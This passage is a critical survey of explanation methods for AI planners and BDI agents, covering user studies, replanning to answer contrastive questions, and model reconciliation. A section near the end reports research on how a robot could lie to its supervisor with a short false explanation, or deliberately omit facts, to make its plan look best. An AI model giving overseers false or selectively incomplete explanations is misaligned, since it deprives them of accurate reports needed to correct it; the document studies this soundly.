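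*Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) reports the second survey, in which respondents imagined a phone assistant that buys a bus ticket for someone who usually walks or cycles home. They preferred the explanation that combined beliefs and preferences. Including a preference multiplied the odds of an explanation being preferred by about eleven, while including a link between actions cut the odds by 69 per cent. The second result counts against the causal links used by the home-theatre assistant, but only one explanation contained a link and it was also the longest, so the researchers advise against dropping links on this evidence. They also found that explanations limited to a single factor were too short.

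### The 2026 user study

Winikoff then tested contrastive explanations on people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Of 161 responses, he removed 30 because the participant failed at least one attention check, and another 27 because answers to the short and long trust questions disagreed. This left 104 responses, split into three groups of about 35: one received full explanations, one received contrastive explanations, and one received none.

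Participants read about two systems, a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. After every scenario they answered whether the system had done what it should (yes, no or unsure), and after the third they rated their trust in the system on a five-point scale. At the end, everyone saw both kinds of explanation for all six scenarios and chose between them.

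| Scenario | Reason given in the contrastive explanation | Explanation preferred | Belief that the system acted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot takes ingredients from the cupboard | all the ingredients are at home | contrastive | higher with contrastive than with full |
| 2. Robot mixes by hand | it has no mixer | contrastive | higher with contrastive than with full |
| 3. Robot flips the pancake with a spatula | it has a spatula | full | lower with full than with none |
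| 4. Drone with a low battery heads for a charging station | it is not at the charging station | full | lower with full than with none |
| 5. Drone hands over supplies | it is with the responder and holding undelivered supplies | no clear preference | no significant difference |
| 6. Drone heads for the depot | it has no supplies and is not at the depot | no clear preference | no significant difference |

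Trust was significantly higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones for both systems. Median trust ratings for contrastive explanations were 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone. The medians for full explanations were 3.0 and 3.17, but the paper is inconsistent about which belongs to which system.

The group that received no explanations had median ratings of 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone, between those of the other two groups. Neither of those groups' ratings differed significantly from the ratings of the group without explanations. As in the home-theatre study, explaining the system's actions did not measurably increase people's confidence in it.

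The results for belief in the system's correctness were more worrying. In scenarios 3 and 4, participants who read full explanations were significantly less likely to think the system had acted correctly than those who read none. Contrastive explanations did not differ significantly from no explanation in any scenario.

On the other measures, the two kinds of explanation received similar ratings for quality and level of detail in every scenario. Participants felt that they understood the system better with contrastive explanations only in scenario 2 (p = 0.041). Across six independent tests, at least one p-value this low would occur by chance about one time in five.

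### Length, wording and the wrong foil

Winikoff concludes that contrastive explanations are more effective, even though people do not consistently prefer them. He suspects that full explanations reduced trust because they were too long or complex, and warns that providing explanations "is not risk-free".

Length is a plausible cause, but the wording could also have contributed. The full explanation in scenario 1 includes the statements that the robot has not collected the ingredients, has not collected everything it needs, and wants to collect everything it needs. In scenarios 5 and 6, as printed in the paper, the full explanations give the drone the task of guiding the first responder, although the request was to deliver supplies. The contrastive explanations don't mention the guiding task. Participants who noticed the mismatch had good reason to trust the drone less, regardless of the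 explanation's length.

The contrastive explanations had a different problem. In scenario 3, the foil was tossing the pancake instead of using the spatula, so the filter removed the fact that the first side was ready and kept only that the robot had a spatula. Winikoff suggests participants weren't thinking of tossing the pancake, which would explain why they preferred the full explanation.

Scenario 4 seems to have the same fault in a worse form. The drone has agreed to guide a responder but then flies towards a charging station. An observer would naturally wonder why it isn't guiding the responder, and the answer is that its battery is low. But the explanation uses charging the battery as the foil, so it gives the fact that the drone is not yet at the charging station and leaves out the low battery. The explanation is true but answers a question that few people would ask. Winikoff's remedy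 is to have users state the foil themselves.

In scenarios 3 and 4, people preferred full explanations when they saw both kinds side by side, but full explanations lowered belief in the system's correctness compared with giving none. A designer who relied on stated preferences would have chosen the version that made people doubt a correct action.

None of the study's explanations, full or contrastive, contains a preference, the component that did best in the earlier surveys. The results therefore concern goals and beliefs, and don't show how people respond to an agent that says it preferred one option to another. Four of the six contrastive explanations also give only one reason, a length that Winikoff and Sidorenko had found too short.

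### Trust in systems that made no mistakes

Winikoff counts higher trust as a success because the system acts sensibly in all six scenarios and so deserves trust. That is reasonable within the study, but as a measure for overseers, trust has the same flaw as certainty in the home-theatre study. An explanation that made every action sound sensible would be dangerous in use, yet it would have scored just as well.

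Testing judgement requires scenarios in which the system makes mistakes. Suppose the robot mixes by hand because it has no record of the mixer on the counter. "I do not have a mixer" would reveal the false belief to anyone who can see the counter, and a useful explanation would *lower* trust. The contrastive version might do this better than the full one, because it isolates the belief that matters. No participant in the study saw such a case, so the results cannot confirm this. Research with people who supervise unmanned vehicles comes closer to testing it.

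For the same reason, the lower confidence after full explanations is hard to interpret. In scenario 4, the full explanation includes the fact that the drone has received no new requests. This might remind a reader that the drone already had a request, to guide a responder, and make her ask whether it should have left. Overseers should ask such questions. The drone was right to recharge in this case, so the doubt counts as an error in the study, but the same habit of checking could help an overseer catch a real mistake in another case.

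### When the tree is not the program

An explanation drawn from a goal-plan tree is faithful only if the agent runs that tree. The user study could not test this, because participants read explanations alongside descriptions of the systems. Software had generated the explanations from trees, and people had then put them into English.

Davies and Esfandiari reduce the gap by using the agent's plans and log. Suppose a household robot orders beer and its owner asks why it did not fetch one from the fridge. Their system finds the plan behind the order and the most similar plan that includes fetching a beer. It lists the conditions that only the second plan requires and searches the log for the event that made each of them false. With Winikoff's method, the explanation would be that there was no beer in the fridge. The log also shows when the robot stopped believing there was any, which the owner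 can check.

The researchers tried the system on three small programs of their own and did not test it on users. If both plans were open, no condition blocked the foil, so the log can explain the choice only if the software recorded how it picks between open plans. Winikoff's method infers a preference in cases like this.

Parts of a robot may also act without input from the agent, and Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, point out that such behaviour would be difficult to explain. They propose sending all of a robot's information through the component that makes the decisions. In their example, a rover inspecting a nuclear waste store goes to waypoint C, and its operator asks why it did not go to B. The rover reports an obstacle on the way to B and could show her an image of it, so that she can judge whether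 the obstacle is real. Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet built the system.

The method also depends on someone having written the tree by hand. This provides meaningful names, such as "get kitchen coffee", for explanations to use, but the tree doesn't include the reasons for its own design. For example, the coffee tree contains no reason for offering only three sources of coffee, and a question about making tea would refer to an option it doesn't contain.

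A numerical optimiser has no such tree. In the problem with 100 parcels, the solver never chooses between the van and the courier as options with conditions. Someone could draw a tree afterwards, with the van as the preferred option and the courier for whatever does not fit, and use it to give fluent answers about what the system wanted and believed. Those answers would match the solution to this small problem, but they could become wrong if the prices or constraints changed, because the solver never used the tree. Winikoff suggests a related extension for agents without BDI plans, which would model their observed behaviour and ascribe beliefs and intentions to them. Such explanations would need separate evidence that the ascribed reasons match what determined the behaviour.

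## A warehouse plan: answering "why not this instead?" by planning again

Two robots, Tom and Jerry, work in a warehouse where six shelves form a ring. Pallet p1 has to go from shelf 3 to shelf 6, and pallet p2 from shelf 6 to shelf 1. Jerry starts at shelf 3 and Tom at shelf 5. A shelf must be set up before a robot can unload a pallet there, and a robot carrying a pallet can't set up a shelf. Only one robot fits at each shelf, and a shelf stays occupied until the departing robot reaches the next one.

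In the planner's solution, Tom sets up shelf 6, then shelf 1, and moves on to shelf 2. Jerry takes p1 to shelf 6, picks up p2 there and takes it to shelf 1. The plan lasts 20.0 minutes, and Krarup and colleagues, who use this example throughout their work, report that no shorter plan exists. An overseer might still wonder why Tom doesn't take p2. Tom reaches shelf 6 after three minutes but leaves the pallet for Jerry, which arrives eight minutes later.

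Winikoff's method for BDI agents would look up the conditions and preferences that distinguish the two options. Krarup and colleagues instead have the planner produce a plan in which Tom takes the pallet, then compare it with the original plan.

### Turning the question into a constraint

The procedure has five steps:

1. The overseer chooses a type of question from a menu and fills in the actions it concerns.
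2. The system expresses her foil as a constraint on the plan.
3. It writes this constraint into the planning model, a step that the researchers call compilation. Every plan for the restricted model is also a plan for the original one.
4. The original planner solves the restricted problem.
5. A separate program checks the new plan against the original model, and the interface shows both plans side by side, with their costs and the differences highlighted.

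She can then ask about either plan, and her constraints can accumulate.

Compilation is necessary because the planning language, PDDL2.1, has no way to state that a plan must include a certain action. It can state goals, however, so the system disguises the constraint as a goal. To make Tom load p2 at shelf 6, it does the following:

1. It invents a fact, "Tom has loaded p2 at shelf 6", which is false at the start.
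2. It gives the loading action an extra effect that makes this fact true.
3. It adds the fact to the goal.

No other action can make the fact true, so every plan that reaches the new goal contains the loading. The planner returns a plan that takes 23.5 minutes:

| | Original plan (20.0 minutes) | Plan in which Tom loads p2 (23.5 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Tom | sets up shelves 6 and 1, moves to shelf 2 | sets up shelves 6 and 1, returns to shelf 6, takes p2 to shelf 1 |
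| Jerry | takes p1 to shelf 6, then p2 to shelf 1 | takes p1 to shelf 5, waits 11 minutes, takes it to shelf 6 |

To forbid an action, the system instead adds a fact such as "Tom has not driven from shelf 1 to shelf 2", which is true at the start and must still be true at the end. The forbidden action makes this fact false, and no action can make it true again.

Constraints on order combine these devices. Suppose the overseer asks why Jerry delivers p1 before p2, rather than after. The system:

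1. forbids both of Jerry's deliveries in their original form;
2. adds a copy of the p2 delivery, with the extra effect "p2 delivery done";
3. adds a copy of the p1 delivery, with "p2 delivery done" as an extra precondition.

Jerry can now deliver p1 only after delivering p2. The new plan takes 27.5 minutes. Jerry drives empty to shelf 1, sets it up and fetches p2, while Tom sets up shelf 6 and goes back for p1. The plan satisfies the constraint because Jerry never delivers p1, so the overseer still doesn't know what would happen if Jerry delivered p2 and then p1. To find out, she would have to add constraints that require Jerry to make both deliveries.

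Small differences in the question can change the answer. Having Tom load p2, at whatever point in the plan, adds 3.5 minutes. If the overseer insists that Tom load p2 at the moment it would otherwise set up shelf 6, the problem has no solution. Both robots would then be holding pallets with no shelf set up, so neither could put its pallet down or prepare a shelf for the other. These are two of the readings that Lindsay found in questions of this kind.

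### Which questions people ask

To decide which constraints to support, Krarup and colleagues collected questions from 15 people with no background in planning. The participants watched animations of three plans, in which a family crossed a river, trucks and aeroplanes delivered six packages, and a robot arranged objects on a grid. They wrote down every question they had, about 11 each. Of the 168 questions, 157 were "why" questions, and the researchers sorted 151 of these into seven types:

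| Question | Times asked | Constraint on the new plan |
|---|---|---|
| Why is action A in the plan, rather than not? | 75 | A must not appear |
| Why is A used at this point, rather than B? | 35 | B takes A's place at this point |
| Why is A not in the plan? | 17 | A must appear |
| Why does A come before B, rather than after? | 10 | the order must be reversed |
| Why is A used outside this time window? | 6 | A may appear only inside the window |
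| Why is A used now, rather than earlier or later? | 6 | A must move by at least the stated time |
| Why is A not used in this time window? | 2 | A must appear in the window, and may appear elsewhere too |

The remaining 17 questions were "how" and "what" questions, or had nothing to do with the plan.

The researchers conclude that about 90 per cent of the questions were contrastive, but this figure depends on how they classified questions without a stated foil. If a participant asked only why an action was in the plan, the researchers assumed that the foil was leaving it out. This puts Fox and colleagues' first question, which often asks what an action is for, into the largest category. For the second and third animations, the researchers also told participants to ask only about decisions in the plan, which favours "why" questions. They did not give this instruction for the first animation,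 but 65 of the 67 questions about it were still "why" questions.

### An action that the new plan doesn't use

Suppose the overseer asks why Tom doesn't set up shelf 4. The system requires the plan to include that action, and the planner returns one that takes 23.0 minutes. Tom drives to shelf 4, sets it up, drives back and carries on as before. No robot uses the shelf, so the overseer learns only that a pointless detour adds three minutes. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service*, the forerunner of this work, contains a similar example in which Tom loads p2 and immediately puts it down again.

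Krarup and colleagues deal with this by having the planner track what the forced action contributes. Each fact in the model gets a marked copy, and the forced action makes the marked copies of its effects true. Any later action that uses a marked fact as a precondition can mark its own effects too, so the marks spread along causal links. The new goal requires at least one of the original goal facts to be marked, so a chain of causal links must connect the forced action to a goal.

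With this requirement, the plan takes 29.0 minutes. Tom sets up shelf 4, fetches p1 from shelf 3, unloads it at shelf 4, loads it again and takes it to shelf 6. Setting up the shelf is now part of a chain that leads to a goal, but only because Tom needlessly puts the pallet down there. The plan would still work if the set-up, unloading and reloading were all removed together. The van's empty trip to the clinic and back showed the same weakness in causal links. The researchers suggest repeatedly banning the actions that make a useless action seem useful and planning again, which could take many runs.

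They also question whether a forced action should always have to contribute. An overseer may want to know whether the schedule has room for an extra task that isn't among the planner's goals, and the first answer, three minutes, is the useful one for her.

### A price without a reason

Tom's last move, from shelf 1 to shelf 2, seems unnecessary because Tom has finished its work. If the overseer asks about it, the system forbids the move and returns a plan that takes 23.5 minutes, the same plan as the one in which Tom had to load p2.

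But the two questions have different answers. Tom moves to shelf 2 because Jerry can't enter shelf 1 while Tom is there. Tom leaves p2 alone because it would otherwise have to set up both shelves before picking up a pallet, then come back for p2 while Jerry waited for shelf 6. The service shows that the alternative takes 3.5 minutes longer and highlights the actions that are new, missing or rescheduled, but it gives neither of these reasons. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that the overseer has to work out for herself how the changed actions affect the cost and how the causal structure has changed.

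Causal links can supply part of what is missing. Tom's last move frees shelf 1, which has to be free for Jerry's final journey. This link explains why the move is in the plan, while planning again shows how much worse the plan would be without it. An overseer considering overruling the planner would probably want to know both.

### Better alternatives and timeouts

A constraint only removes plans, so it can't lower the best possible cost. Let *c* be the cost of the original plan and *c′* the cost of the plan that the planner finds under the constraint. If *c′* is lower than *c*, the original plan was not the best. If *c′* is higher, the difference *c′* − *c* is only an upper limit on the extra cost, because the planner may have missed a lower-cost plan that includes the foil. In the warehouse, no alternative can take less than 20.0 minutes, but the planner isn't guaranteed to find the best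 plan, so having Tom load p2 might add less than 3.5 minutes.

To measure how these constraints affect planning, Krarup and colleagues took 12 problems from planning competitions and generated ten random questions of each type for each problem, 840 in total. The planner had three minutes per question, or six for one difficult problem about stacking crates. For every problem, the median increase in the time to find a first plan was under four seconds. Some constraints made planning faster, by up to 245 seconds, presumably because they ruled out dead ends in the search.

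On the harder problems, many of the random constraints led to better plans than the original. The largest improvement shortened a plan of 256 time units by 85, about a third. An experienced overseer might find improvements more often by choosing constraints that target weaknesses in the plan. When an alternative plan is better, the researchers recommend acknowledging that it appears better and showing which differences account for the improvement. This answer is also faithful, since the planner had no good reason to reject the alternative.

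For 86 of the 840 questions, the planner found no plan in time. Forbidding an action caused 30 of these failures, including all ten attempts on each of the two smallest problems about scheduling a space station crew. One of those problems had a plan of only 12 actions, and the researchers suspect that some of them were indispensable, but the planner could not confirm this. The service reports only that it found no plan, so the overseer can't tell whether no plan exists or the planner needed more time. If she concludes that her idea is impossible, she may drop a good one.

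A second test added constraints to each of 30 problems, one at a time, up to a total of 12, with five minutes for each attempt. Twenty problems were still solvable with all 12 constraints. Failures usually followed a single difficult constraint rather than a gradual build-up, so a long conversation isn't necessarily slower than a short one.

### A study of satisfaction

The researchers then asked 20 volunteers to imagine working in the warehouse and to question the plan until they were satisfied they understood it. They randomly assigned ten people to the full interface and ten to a version that showed the two plans without highlighting the differences or the costs. The first group asked 5.1 questions and spent 24.2 minutes on average, compared with 3.7 questions and 21.1 minutes for the second.

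Participants rated statements about the explanations on a five-point scale. The median rating was 4 with highlighting and 3 without it. The researchers report t = 5.57 and p ≈ 0.0000001 for this difference, but that p-value is too small for a comparison of 20 people. It fits about 160 independent answers, which suggests that the analysis counted each person's rating of each statement as a separate observation. This makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

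Both groups could ask questions and receive new plans, so the study tested only whether highlighting helps, not whether planning again does. It also measured how satisfied people were with the explanations, but not whether they understood the plan or could spot a bad one. The written comments are more informative. Participants liked comparing plans, but several wanted to know the logic behind the planner's choices, which the service does not explain when it shows how much worse an alternative plan would be. One participant expected "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else".

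### Plans with continuous change

Sarwar applies the same procedure, under the name "re-model and re-plan", to hybrid systems such as a moving car or a generator that burns fuel. Sarwar also adds questions about why an action occurs so many times, why the plan isn't faster and why it doesn't have fewer steps. The last two don't mention an action, because the foil is any plan below a certain duration or length.

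Sarwar and colleagues developed a tool that searches for the best alternative by bisection. If the planner has found an alternative that takes 40 minutes but none under 20, the tool can search for one under 30 and keep halving the remaining range after each search. This works well if a failed search means that no such plan exists, but for hybrid systems it often doesn't mean that. Planning for these systems is undecidable in general, which means that no algorithm can determine for every problem whether a plan exists. The planner may therefore fail even when a plan exists, and the bisection may stop short of a better plan.

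Sarwar's remedy is bounded reachability analysis, which checks whether the system could reach the goal within fixed limits, allowing a small tolerance in the numbers (0.01 in the tests). If it couldn't, no plan exists within those limits. This result is stronger than a timeout, although a longer plan might still succeed.

The thesis also looks for reasons why a hybrid problem has no solution. One method lists the sequences of discrete steps that might lead to the goal and uses linear programming to check whether each is feasible given the constraints on the continuous quantities. If a sequence isn't feasible, the method reports an irreducible infeasible set, a group of constraints that can't all hold but could if any one were dropped. Another method identifies waypoints that every route to the goal must pass through, then uses reachability analysis on the parts of the problem between them.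 An overseer could then learn, for instance, that a vehicle can't reach a bridge that every route crosses, which is much more informative than "no plan found".

### What the solver has to provide

According to *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service*, the service needs access to the model so that it can add constraints, but it can treat the planner as a closed box, without examining its search. A company could therefore switch to a faster planner and keep the same explanation service, as long as the new planner accepts the same modelling language. The drawback is that the answer compares two plans without explaining how the planner arrived at the first one.

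The approach also suits numerical optimisation. The solver for the 100 parcels can take a constraint such as *x* = 50 directly, without invented facts. But a question about which delivery comes first cannot be expressed as a constraint unless the model includes delivery times. Symbolic planners have the same limit, since the overseer and the planner have to use the same names for actions and objects.

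Forced choices can be useless in numerical models too. Suppose a variable is 1 if the depot hires a second van and 0 if it doesn't. If the overseer asks why the depot doesn't hire one, the solver might set the variable to 1, add the hire cost and leave the van empty. The model has no causal links to prevent this, but the service could require the van to carry a minimum number of parcels. Someone would have to choose that number, and the answer to the overseer would depend on it.

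In all these cases, the overseer imposes a decision and keeps the prices, capacities and distances fixed. Counterfactual explanations instead change these data until the solver would choose her alternative without an added constraint. A rover's route planner can be rerun with either change, but a trained policy that maps each situation directly to an action may have no place to add a constraint.

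## A robot that tucks its arm: correcting the overseer's model

Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm, has to tuck in the arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. To an overseer who doesn't know this, the tucking looks like a wasted step. If she asked a replanning service like the one in the warehouse why the robot doesn't just drive, the service would forbid tucking, plan again and report that it found no plan. She still wouldn't know the one fact that explains the step, which is that the robot may topple if it drives without tucking.

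Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, argue that plans often puzzle people because the best plan in the planner's model can look wasteful or impossible in theirs. They call an explanation that stays within the planner's model a "soliloquy". Their alternative, model reconciliation, is to correct the person's model until the plan makes sense in it. A robot can sometimes avoid explaining by doing what people expect, but here that would mean driving with its arm out.

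### One missing precondition

In their example, the robot has to carry a block from one location to another. Its planning model contains three facts that the human's model lacks:

- **A:** moving requires a tucked arm.
- **B:** moving requires a lowered torso.
- **C:** tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

In both models, crouching is a separate action that only lowers the torso. The robot plans to pick up the block, tuck its arm, move and put the block down. The human expects the same plan without the tucking. The table shows how the robot's plan looks to her as she learns different facts, with every action weighted equally.

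| Facts she knows | Best plan in her model | The robot's plan in her model |
|---|---|---|
| none | pick up, move, put down | one step too long |
| A | pick up, tuck, move, put down | best |
| B | pick up, crouch, move, put down | fails, because the torso is still raised |
| C | pick up, move, put down | one step too long |
| A and B | pick up, tuck, crouch, move, put down | fails, because the torso is still raised |
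| A and C | pick up, tuck, move, put down | best |
| B and C | pick up, tuck or crouch, move, put down | tied for best |
| A, B and C | pick up, tuck, move, put down | best |

Telling her fact A is enough to make the robot's plan the best one in her model, even though she still doesn't know B or C.

### The smallest explanation, and one that lasts

To compare two models, Chakraborti and colleagues write each as a set of statements, such as "move has precondition arm tucked", "the goal includes block at location 2" or "tuck has cost 1". The problem then has the following parts:

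- *M*ᴿ is the robot's model, and *M*ᴴ is the human's approximation of it.
- cost(π, *M*) is the total cost of plan π if it reaches the goal in model *M*, and infinity if it doesn't.
- best(*M*) is the lowest cost of any plan in *M*. The robot's plan π is optimal in its own model, so cost(π, *M*ᴿ) = best(*M*ᴿ).
- An explanation *E* is a set of changes to *M*ᴴ. Each change adds a statement that *M*ᴿ contains or removes one that it doesn't.

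An explanation is *complete* if cost(π, *M*ᴴ + *E*) = best(*M*ᴴ + *E*), which means the human can no longer think of a better plan. The *minimally complete* explanation is the complete one with the fewest changes. In the example, it is fact A.

This explanation can stop working if the human later learns fact B. She will conclude from A and B together that the robot has to tuck and then crouch. She will then expect the plan she had accepted to fail, even though everything she has learned is true.

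A *monotonic* explanation avoids this, because it stays complete whichever of the remaining differences she learns afterwards. The smallest one here has two facts. The researchers give B and C, but the table shows that A and C would also work. A and C seem the better choice, because someone who knows only B and C will think that crouching works just as well and may ask why the robot tucks its arm. The definition allows B and C because it counts a plan that ties for best as optimal.

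### Searching through models

The search for a minimally complete explanation starts from the human's model and tries the smallest sets of changes first. For each changed model, a planner computes an optimal plan, and the search stops once the robot's plan is as good as that one. Ten differences between the human's model and the robot's give 1,024 possible models, so the search prioritizes changes involving actions in the robot's plan or in the plan the human expects.

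The search for a monotonic explanation runs in the other direction, starting from the robot's model and looking for the largest set of differences that the robot can safely leave unmentioned. If leaving out a set spoils the plan, the search can skip every larger set that contains it. In four block-stacking problems with ten differences, it examined between 32 and 128 models.

Chakraborti and colleagues tested these searches on standard planning problems. They created each human model by deleting random preconditions and effects from the robot's model. For block stacking and rovers, minimally complete explanations needed to correct only one to three of the ten differences between the models. For logistics they needed to correct four or five out of five, so the robot had to disclose almost everything. On one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and almost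 two hours with ten.

A faster version replaces the optimality test with simpler checks, such as whether every action contributes a causal link. On two logistics problems, it returned three changes, but the smallest complete explanation had five, so the human could still have found a better plan. No people took part in these tests, and random deletions may not resemble real misconceptions.

### A truck that runs out of fuel

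*A Logic-Based Explanation Generation Framework for Classical and Hybrid Planning Problems* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2022) represents the planner's model and the human's model as sets of logical formulas. An explanation is a set of formulas from the planner's model that, once the human's model includes them, lets her derive that the plan works or is optimal. The method also covers hybrid systems because the formulas can include arithmetic. The researchers tested such an explanation on people.

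Participants recruited through Prolific had to plan a truck's delivery of a package from city A to city E. The truck burned 2 gallons per mile, but the researchers told participants that it burned 1. At the lower rate the truck could go straight to its destination, while at the true rate it had to refuel in city C or stall on the way. The study had two stages:

1. Participants made the shortest plan they could with the model they had been given, using an editor that checked whether the plan worked.
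2. The researchers told them that the model contained errors and asked them to correct their plans, this time without the checker. One group saw an explanation in text and animation. The control group learned only which of their actions were wrong.

The researchers recruited 50 people for each group, then excluded those who failed the first stage and those whose plans already included refuelling. Of the 35 participants left in the explanation group, 32 (91 per cent) produced a plan that worked, compared with 9 of the 37 (24 per cent) left in the control group. The explanation group answered an average of six out of eight comprehension questions correctly.

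This is stronger evidence than the home theatre, coffee agent and warehouse studies provide, because it measures what people could do after an explanation rather than how certain, trusting or satisfied they felt. The exclusions are unlikely to explain such a large gap, since the same criteria applied to both groups.

The experiment is weaker evidence for model reconciliation in particular. The models differed in only one number, so nobody had to choose which differences to mention, and the researchers wrote the explanation by hand. Any method that revealed the true fuel rate might have worked as well. The researchers also knew exactly what participants believed, because they had supplied the belief themselves.

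### Guessing what the overseer believes

Outside an experiment, no one gives the planner the overseer's model. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls it unrealistic to assume that an assistive robot knows the model of the person it helps, since people would find it cumbersome to describe everything they believe.

An explanation can fail if the robot misjudges what the overseer knows. Suppose the person watching Fetch already knows that moving requires a lowered torso, but the robot's estimate of her model doesn't include this. The robot tells her that moving requires a tucked arm. She now knows both facts, but a plan she expected to fail still looks to her as if it will fail. A monotonic explanation would have worked, because it holds up whichever other true facts she knows. It can still fail if she has a false belief that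 the robot hasn't anticipated, such as that tucking the arm makes the robot drop the block.

Researchers have tried several ways to relax the assumption. Sarwar describes a method that looks for one explanation suited to a set of possible human models. In their 2020 survey, Chakraborti and colleagues note that the human's model serves only to filter what is worth telling her, so a system could instead learn to predict which information will make a step understandable. In the 2026 assistive robotics work, a language model uses the user's question and the robot's data to predict how the user's model differs from the robot's. No one then has to write down the user's beliefs, but the prediction could be wrong.

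Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, represent the uncertainty directly. Each belief that the human may hold has a weight, and a possible state of the world is more probable the greater the total weight of the beliefs that are true in it. Their worked example uses abstract letters, but it fits a story about a robot on a sloping floor:

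- The robot knows that it is on the ground floor, that this floor slopes, and that a sloping floor requires it to tuck its arm.
- The human probably believes that the robot is on the ground floor and that the ground floor doesn't slope. Each belief has a weight of 2.
- She has no opinion about whether the robot must tuck, so the probability is 0.5.

If the robot tells her only the rule about sloping floors, the probability rises to 0.55, because she still thinks the floor is probably level. If she also accepts that the floor slopes, it rises to 1. But under her existing beliefs, the rule and the slope together have a probability of less than 0.1, so she may not believe the explanation.

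The researchers score explanations by how much they raise the probability of the conclusion, with a bonus for plausibility. With the settings in the example, the full explanation scores 1.04 and the rule alone 0.59, so the full explanation ranks higher even though the overseer is likely to reject it. The researchers therefore require a second part that identifies the belief that conflicts with the explanation, here that the ground floor doesn't slope. Once she gives up that belief, the probability of the explanation rises to 0.5. The remaining doubt is about the rule, which she has no reason yet to accept or reject.

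### Errors in the planner's own model

All of these methods treat the planner's model as correct. Vasileiou and colleagues defend this by arguing that explanations come from the planner's perspective. That justifies calling an explanation faithful to the model, but such an explanation can still pass the model's errors on to the overseer.

Suppose the truck in the fuel study really burned 1 gallon per mile and the planner's model set the rate too high. The same explanation would have led most participants to replace a good plan with an unnecessary detour, and the correction rate would still have been 91 per cent. If the planner's rate were too low, an overseer who accepted the correction would approve a plan that left the truck stranded.

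Chakraborti and colleagues also allow for the human to dispute the explanation and the robot to update its model. Model reconciliation makes this easier than a comparison of costs would, because a driver can check a specific claim such as "The truck burns 2 gallons per mile." But the search treats every difference as the overseer's mistake, so someone would have to design the interface to invite disagreement. The search also can't expose an error that the overseer shares with the robot, because their models don't differ on that point.

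### False explanations that satisfy the listener

The 2017 paper ends by noting that the robot could deceive people if its explanations no longer had to agree with its own model. Chakraborti and Kambhampati work out how in *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?* In their example, a robot inside a damaged building has to photograph the swimming pool for a supervisor outside. It plans a roundabout route because rubble blocks the shorter ones. The supervisor's map predates the damage and shows a direct route through the engine room, so she asks why the robot isn't taking it.

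A true explanation has to mention rubble in two places. The robot could instead satisfy the overseer with one false statement, either that no door connects the engine room to the pool or that rubble blocks that door. Either statement would make the roundabout route the best one in her model. A search for the shortest explanation would therefore choose a lie if false statements were allowed. The plan doesn't even have to be optimal in the robot's own model, since the search can look for any changes to the overseer's model that make the plan seem best to her.

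Chakraborti and Kambhampati reply that such behaviour doesn't arise by accident, because someone has to remove the requirement that explanations agree with the planner's model. They add that lying is computationally harder, since there are many more false models to search than true ones. That difficulty offers little protection, because a search that tries single changes first could find a one-statement lie before it reaches the true two-statement explanation.

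They make an exception for omissions. A robot giving a minimal explanation deliberately leaves misconceptions it knows about uncorrected if they don't affect the plan. In the swimming pool example, the supervisor later learns that a wall beside the pool has collapsed and asks why the robot didn't come in that way. The robot then has to reveal another blockage that it knew about from the start.

The true and false explanations both leave the supervisor with no better plan to suggest, so her satisfaction can't be used to detect a lie. A separate program could catch false statements by checking each one against the planner's model, as the warehouse service checks its alternative plans. It would not catch omissions or errors in the model itself.

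People sometimes accept such lies. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, asked 147 people to imagine a search-and-rescue team in which one member gives a teammate a short false explanation because communication is limited. Participants leaned towards accepting the lie, and about 60 per cent accepted it when they would be the ones lying to a robot. That support disappeared if the teammate would later find out, except when the teammate was a robot.

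Participants were more favourable still to a true explanation that played no part in the planning, for example that two areas of the building don't connect. Only 15 per cent opposed it when one human gave it to another, and support was stronger when a robot gave it. Participants evidently cared more about whether an explanation was true than whether it was faithful to the planning. However, the questions were hypothetical, and participants were told that the false information would help, which a real overseer couldn't know.

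### When the model is an objective with weights

Besides preconditions and effects, the 2017 model reconciliation method can correct the overseer's beliefs about action costs. Krarup and colleagues note that preferences and optimisation criteria could also count as part of the model. For a numerical planner, the overseer's model might differ from the planner's in a weight in the objective.

Suppose the depot with 100 parcels also wants to limit its emissions. The van costs 3 euros per parcel and emits 1 kilogram of carbon dioxide, while a bicycle courier costs 5 euros and emits none. The planner counts each kilogram as 0.50 euros, so a parcel costs 3.50 euros by van, and it fills the van's 60 places. The overseer assumes that the planner counts a kilogram as 4 euros. A parcel would then cost 7 euros by van, so she expects every parcel to go by courier. Telling her that the planner uses 0.50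 euros explains why it fills the van.

Counting differences works less well for numbers than for facts. If the planner's objective were in cents and the overseer's in euros, every coefficient would differ even though the objectives were equivalent. Choosing the correction that changes the numbers least can produce a false explanation. Any weight up to 2 euros makes the planner's solution optimal, so the smallest sufficient correction would be to tell her, falsely, that the weight is 2 euros. The rule that every change must come from the planner's own model prevents this, and a numerical version would have to keep that rule.

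The truck's fuel rate can be measured, but the weight on emissions reflects how much the depot should pay to avoid a kilogram of them, which no measurement determines. If the overseer is wrong about which weight the planner used, model reconciliation can correct her. But if she thinks a kilogram ought to count as 4 euros, the explanation has shown her why the plan is wrong for her purposes, and the planner's weight should change.

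## Goals that cannot all be met: explaining conflicts

An overseer can accept every fact the plan is based on and still find that it leaves out something she wants. Suppose an inspection crew has 10 hours and three sites to visit. The bridge takes 4 hours, the dam 5 and the tunnel 6. The planner assigns the crew to the bridge and the tunnel, and the overseer asks why the plan leaves out the dam.

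Visiting all three sites would take 15 hours, so "there isn't enough time" is true, but she can't tell from it which goals conflict. The crew can visit the bridge and one other site, taking 9 hours with the dam or 10 with the tunnel. It can't visit both the dam and the tunnel, because together they take 11 hours. These two goals form the only conflict set in this problem.

### What the overseer could give up

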